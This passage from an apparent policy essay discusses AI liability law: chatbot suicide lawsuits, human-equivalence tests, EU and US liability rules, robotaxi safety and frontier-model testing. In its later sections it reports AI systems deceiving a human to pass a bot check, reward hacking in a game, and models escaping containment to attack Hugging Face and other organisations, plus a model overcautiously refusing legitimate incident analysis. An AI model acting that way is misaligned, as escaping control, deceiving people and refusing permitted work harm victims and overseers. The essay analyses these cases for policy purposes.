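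Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over her son's suicide, alleging that the chatbot's design was defective. In May 2025 a Florida judge let the case go ahead despite the companies' First Amendment objections, and two digital rights groups urged higher courts to consider users' right to receive information from chatbots. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no appeals ruling on whether a chatbot's words get the same protection as a person's. In July, De Vynck's *Who takes responsibility for AI?* reported that none of the lawsuits over chatbots encouraging self-harm or advising on crimes had reached trial.

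Officials have come closest to using MacCarthy's test in a criminal investigation. In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced an inquiry into OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had advised the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University on where and when to attack. If a person had been on the other end of the screen, Uthmeier said, "we would be charging them with murder". OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available on the internet and had not encouraged any crime.

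Both sides could accept the comparison with a human and still disagree about the result. A friend who knew why the man was asking might be an accomplice, while a librarian who answered the same questions innocently would not be. MacCarthy's test leaves open how much the imaginary human knows. That gap is serious wherever liability depends on knowledge or intent, so the test is more useful for careless advice than for crime.

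### Harm with no human counterpart

Chatbots can also cause harm in ways that no person could. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, took his own life after talking to ChatGPT for hours a day over several weeks. His family's lawyer told De Vynck that chatbots feel like a personal relationship and tend to isolate the user. OpenAI says that Raine got around its safeguards and that ChatGPT directed him to a crisis hotline 74 times in five months. Comparing a chatbot to a friend might let the company off too easily, because no friend is available at all hours and a friend usually has no legal duty to prevent a suicide. An ordinary product liability claim about the chatbot's design seems to suit this case better, and MacCarthy wants victims to pursue such claims as well.

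Ramakrishnan gives a starker example, in which an AI assistant that runs a smart home malfunctions and the house burns down. No human job supplies a useful standard for judging the assistant. But Ramakrishnan is more worried about cases in which the AI is easy to compare to a human and the victim still gets nothing. Suppose a business owner tells an AI agent to keep her company profitable, and the agent defrauds a stranger. Negligence law generally doesn't require people to take care to avoid causing strangers purely financial losses. A developer that carelessly released the agent would therefore generally not be liable for the stranger's loss, just as the owner of an escaped parrot wouldn't be liable if its chatter about the stock market cost a listener money.

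Ramakrishnan would make two changes to negligence law:

- Developers would have a duty to take care not to release AI agents that behave in ways that would be intentional torts or crimes if a comparable human did the same. Fraud is one example, and the outrageous infliction of emotional distress is another.
- When a model did behave like this, or clearly violated people's legitimate expectations of safety, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong.

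The second change would help with the problem MacCarthy stressed for cars, that the company holds nearly all the information. But the developer could still win by persuading the jury that it had taken reasonable care. Under MacCarthy's rule, the provider would have to pay whenever a human adviser would, however carefully it had built the chatbot. His rule is better for victims, but Ramakrishnan's is easier for a judge to adopt because it keeps the focus on the company's own conduct, as negligence law always has.

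Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, opposes all special rules for AI. Lyons argues that a job applicant rejected because of race suffers the same harm whether the cause was a biased supervisor, a faulty spreadsheet or an algorithm, so the law should treat all three alike. Lyons also fears that special rules discourage companies from using AI and favour large firms that can afford the compliance costs. Lyons mainly criticises Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and New York City's audits of hiring software, and prefers Utah's approach, under which using AI is no defence to a consumer protection claim.

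MacCarthy's basic test mostly withstands this criticism, because it makes the company liable only when a human would be. The criticism does apply to his licensing rule, which could penalise a chatbot for general health information that anyone may print in a book. The fraud case is a problem for Lyons. Lyons says that if the law leaves a gap, the fault is with the law and not the tool, which suggests fixing the law for everyone. But Ramakrishnan points out that a general duty to prevent fraud by others would be far too broad and might make a programming teacher liable when a pupil later cheats people online, so at least some rules probably do have to be specific to AI.

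### When one company's chatbot runs on another's model

MacCarthy places responsibility on the companies that provide chatbots to the public. If a clinic offers a therapy chatbot that runs on another company's model, his wording suggests that the clinic is responsible. But he reasons that responsibility belongs to the people who decide what the chatbot can say, and that would also include the developer, because it trained the model that the clinic chose how to use. MacCarthy doesn't settle in the article which of them should pay.

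The AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025) would usually make the developer pay. A deployer such as the clinic would be liable as if it were the developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise the clinic could have the case against it dismissed, as long as the developer was in court and able to pay. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the clinic would be liable in its place and could try to recover the money later. The bill would also void terms and conditions that waive users' rights or unreasonably limit liability, which is consistent with some of MacCarthy's suspicion of disclaimers.

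The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is tougher on the clinic. Inside Privacy notes that victims of defective AI software can claim for psychological harm and don't have to prove fault. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for injuries to people but not for lost money. So the clinic would probably have to pay an injured patient if it had put its name on the chatbot. Moffatt, who lost only money, would get nothing under the directive but would have a good claim under MacCarthy's test.

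The European rule is simpler for the patient, who knows the clinic's name but may not know whose model it uses. The American bill puts the cost on the company best able to fix the model. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, suggested to Axios a compromise in which the leading AI labs would usually bear primary responsibility, and companies that host or deploy their models would share it when their own choices contributed to the harm. Lior's compromise fits MacCarthy's reasoning better than his own wording does.

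The American bill has not advanced. Senator Dick Durbin introduced it in September 2025, and wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act*, a page that tracks the bill, shows no action since its referral to the Judiciary Committee the same day. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Hawley, its co-sponsor, has since proposed a narrower bill on hacking by AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that it would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, which divides responsibility more evenly than the AI LEAD Act.

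The European directive is already law, but member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. In June, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only about a third of them had published draft bills. The new rules cover products that go on the market after 8 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. The EU has withdrawn a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament were split over whether to bring such rules back.

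## Can liability take the place of safety regulation?

MacCarthy does not think liability can take the place of safety regulation. At the end of his Brookings commentary on self-driving cars, he admits that his preferred combination of rules gives manufacturers only a weak incentive to build cars safer than human drivers. He thinks lawsuits can compensate people and, at most, help stop self-driving cars from making the roads more dangerous than they are now. If policymakers want the roads to be safer than they are now, he thinks regulators should set that requirement in advance.

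### Why the incentive stops at the human level

Suppose a robotaxi fleet has 100 crashes a year with average losses of $50,000, and a competent human driver would have avoided ten of them. Under the human driver standard, the company pays $500,000 for those ten, so it has a good reason to prevent them. Suppose its engineers could also prevent 20 of the other 90 crashes by making the cars react faster. Victims' losses would fall by $1 million a year, but the company would save nothing because it isn't liable for those crashes under this standard. The victims could still sue under product liability, but MacCarthy expects most such claims to fail.

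MacCarthy suggests a performance rule instead. Regulators could design a test in which a pedestrian suddenly appears, and require cars to respond within a set time that no human driver could match. He doesn't propose a number, but a car at 30 mph covers 44 feet every second, so cutting its reaction time from 1.5 seconds to half a second would stop it 44 feet sooner. Victims wouldn't have to prove that faster technology existed, because the regulator would already have decided that it did.

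Performance rules would require a more ambitious regulator in the United States. MacCarthy says that federal and Californian regulators must go beyond their present recall systems, though he leaves the details for later. Reaction time is also one of the easier things to test. Writing a test for driving into wet cement before any car has done it is much harder, but the human driver standard covers that mistake even if nobody foresaw it. This is a good reason to keep both lawsuits and performance rules.

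However, MacCarthy's argument applies only to the human driver standard, and it doesn't show that liability in general can't improve safety further. Under strict liability, the company in the example would pay for all 100 crashes, so faster reactions would save it $1 million a year. MacCarthy gave up that incentive when he rejected strict liability as too harsh, so he needs regulation more than a supporter of strict liability would.

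### How much does a human standard still demand?

MacCarthy thinks the safety level of human driving is already high. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, and 42,795 people died in traffic accidents. He concludes that human drivers are involved in a fatal accident only about once every 100 million miles. But those figures give one death about every 75 million miles. Fatal accidents are rarer than deaths because one accident can kill several people, but this explains only a small part of the gap. His figure would require an average of 1.3 deaths per fatal accident, and the real average is about 1.1.

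If a regulator used his figure as a target, a fleet with one fatal accident every 90 million miles would miss it despite being safer than human drivers.

The national average also differs from the legal standard. The national figures include drivers who were drunk, asleep or looking at their phones, whereas MacCarthy's standard excludes them. A fleet could therefore match the average death rate and still lose many lawsuits.

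Waymo's cars seem to be much safer than the average human driver. In a 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, mostly Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with human crash rates in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The study covers too few miles to show much about deaths alone. At the human rate of one death per 75 million miles, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have nearly an even chance of killing nobody over the distance studied.

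If these results hold, Waymo would have to do little more overall to meet the human driver standard. The standard would still make the company pay for the occasional absurd mistake, and it would put more pressure on a newcomer with worse cars. But Waymo reached this level of safety without the performance rule that MacCarthy wants, so companies evidently have other reasons to exceed the human level. A robotaxi company can lose its customers or its permit after one serious crash. The case for a performance rule is probably strongest for companies that care less about their reputation than Waymo does.

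### From distant risk to required testing

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have no record like the one for road deaths. MacCarthy used to think that addressing their worst dangers could wait. In *Are AI existential risks real*, published by Brookings in July 2025, he argued that policymakers and researchers should devote most of their time to more urgent problems. He thought that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, was remote. Progress from larger training runs seemed to be slowing, and in one survey 76% of 475 AI researchers doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce general intelligence. He wrote that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary human technician.

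That last judgement now looks wrong. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the leading labs' code and doing a growing share of their research.

MacCarthy still called it extremely risky to build generally intelligent systems before researchers had made progress on misalignment, the problem of AI systems doing something other than what their developers intended. In one of his examples, an AI agent trained to collect points in a racing game learned to go round in circles instead of finishing the race. In another, GPT-4 pretended to have a vision impairment so that a human worker would help it get past a test designed to keep out bots. As a remedy, he proposed more research in 2025, but not required testing or new liability rules.

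A year later he wanted testing to be compulsory. In his 2026 Just Security article, he argued that all sufficiently capable models should undergo tests before release and regularly afterwards. The tests would cover three risks:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of human control

A model that failed could not enter the American market, and regulators could withdraw one that had passed if later tests revealed a flaw.

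MacCarthy was responding to a dispute over Chinese models. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a cheap model that scored near the top of industry benchmarks. Eleven days later it published the model's weights, so anyone could download, modify and run it. American officials accused Moonshot of copying from Anthropic and discussed ways to restrict Chinese models. MacCarthy thought they were confusing safety with protectionism, and that American and Chinese models should have to pass the same tests.

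He also had new evidence of danger. An OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, after OpenAI failed to contain it during testing. Anthropic then reported that its models had escaped onto the internet and attacked three organisations. Both companies found out only days or weeks later.

So MacCarthy moved from supporting research on a problem he considered distant to supporting legal requirements for one he considers urgent. He does not say he now expects superintelligence soon, and a model can escape from a test without being superintelligent. That September he was one of 19 contributors to *Is the AI existential threat real* (2026), a Brookings collection by Klein, Kerry and colleagues on the risks and the regulation needed to prevent them.

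### Why lawsuits are still needed

MacCarthy doesn't mention liability in the Just Security article. He probably hadn't given up on it, since only weeks earlier he and Schonander had urged Congress to affirm that AI companies are responsible for their products. But his evidence shows why testing alone is not enough. The model that attacked Hugging Face escaped while OpenAI was testing it, so a rule about which models may enter the market would have applied too late to prevent the attack. A duty to take reasonable care applies during testing too, and Hugging Face could in principle sue for its losses.

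Testing has a clear advantage over lawsuits when the developer is abroad. An American who won a case against Moonshot might never collect, and Moonshot could blame whoever had modified the model. With a market access rule, the government could at least stop American companies from using the model. This power is limited once the weights are public, so testing open models matters far more before release than after. If a regulator found a flaw in Kimi K3 a month after its release, it could order cloud providers to stop offering the model, but it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

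A regulator can also be too strict. When Hugging Face was attacked, it first tried to use an American model to respond, but the model's safeguards wrongly flagged the request as attempted hacking. The company then used GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, to analyse the intrusion. A cyber test that failed every model capable of analysing an attack would have kept GLM 5.2 off the market.

MacCarthy leaves open who should run the tests. He mentions an industry body supervised by government, as Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has proposed, and a bill under which a federal centre would oversee approved auditors. He might prefer a neutral international agency whose assessments every government would accept. He notes that China already screens models before release, though to control their political content, and that the American standards agency NIST has already done a preliminary analysis of Kimi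 K3. These examples suggest that testing is feasible, but they are weak evidence for his claim that passing the tests would reduce the risk to "a manageable level".

### When the damage is too large to pay for

Catastrophes are especially hard for tort law to deter, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a $100 billion disaster would bankrupt it, a $1 trillion disaster would cost it no more, so the threat of damages gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger one. This problem rarely arises with car crashes, but it would with a pandemic started with the help of an AI model.

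Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, nevertheless wants strict liability to be one of the main tools against frontier risk. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposed making companies pay for possible catastrophes in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases that arise from the same danger. Suppose a weakness in a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $1 billion. If the same weakness is also likely to cause ten small accidents, a court could add $100 million to the damages for each. The company would then face the full $1 billion while it could still pay. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance.

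The Hugging Face attack is close to the cases Weil has in mind, since a victim suffered a limited loss from a model that its developer had failed to control. MacCarthy saw the attack as a reason for testing. Under Weil's approach, OpenAI could also have to pay for the risk that the next escape would be much worse.

Even under strict liability, a victim must prove that the AI caused her loss. Weil's scheme also requires the court to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened, and experts disagree widely about such probabilities. The scheme would also be hard to reconcile with American law, which normally reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court has indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. If each small accident in the example caused $5 million of harm, the punitive damages Weil would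 add would be 20 times the compensation. Tesla is contesting a punitive award that is less than five times the compensation.

Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, would rather rely on contracts than expand tort liability. A hospital that buys an AI system can negotiate over who pays for mistakes, which records the developer must keep and what counts as a failure. These terms could solve much of the problem of proof between companies able to bargain. But they don't help people who have no contract with the developer, such as those who fall ill in a pandemic that its model helped to start. And even a developer that has promised to pay for a catastrophe can't pay more than it is worth.

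Ball makes a separate proposal for the most advanced models in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Government would license private bodies to set safety standards, and developers who chose to meet those standards would get protection from tort claims. These bodies resemble the industry body that MacCarthy mentions, but MacCarthy would make passing the tests a condition of entering the market and offers no protection from lawsuits in return. If a private body set its standards too low under Ball's plan, the standards could fail to protect people from harm, and those harmed could be unable to bring tort claims.

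The disagreement is partly about who knows enough to make AI safe. Weil relies on the developers, who can look for the best precautions once they have to pay for the risk. Ball doubts that government agencies can keep up and prefers specialised private bodies. MacCarthy trusts public or international testers to recognise a dangerous model, which would be difficult given that the developers themselves failed to notice that their models had escaped. Weil's reliance on developers has the same weakness, because a company can't take precautions against behaviour it hasn't detected, however much it would have to pay.

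The law professor Catherine Sharkey proposes a way to combine liability with regulation. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 essay for the website Lawfare, she uses medical products as her model, because regulators review many of them before sale and patients can also bring product liability claims. Lawsuits can reveal dangers that the reviewers missed, and the reviewers' files can help a victim prove a defect. If victims could see the test results, this would ease MacCarthy's complaint that manufacturers hold nearly all the information. But a bankrupt company still could not pay, so for the largest disasters this approach depends almost entirely on the review before release.

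Medical law also shows how regulation can weaken liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a high-risk medical device blocks many state-law claims over its design and warnings. Congress could give AI developers the same protection in exchange for testing. MacCarthy would probably object, because in his commentary on cars he agreed with Villasenor that innovation did not require Congress to override state law just to help manufacturers escape liability. But he has not said whether people should still be able to sue a developer whose frontier model passes its tests.
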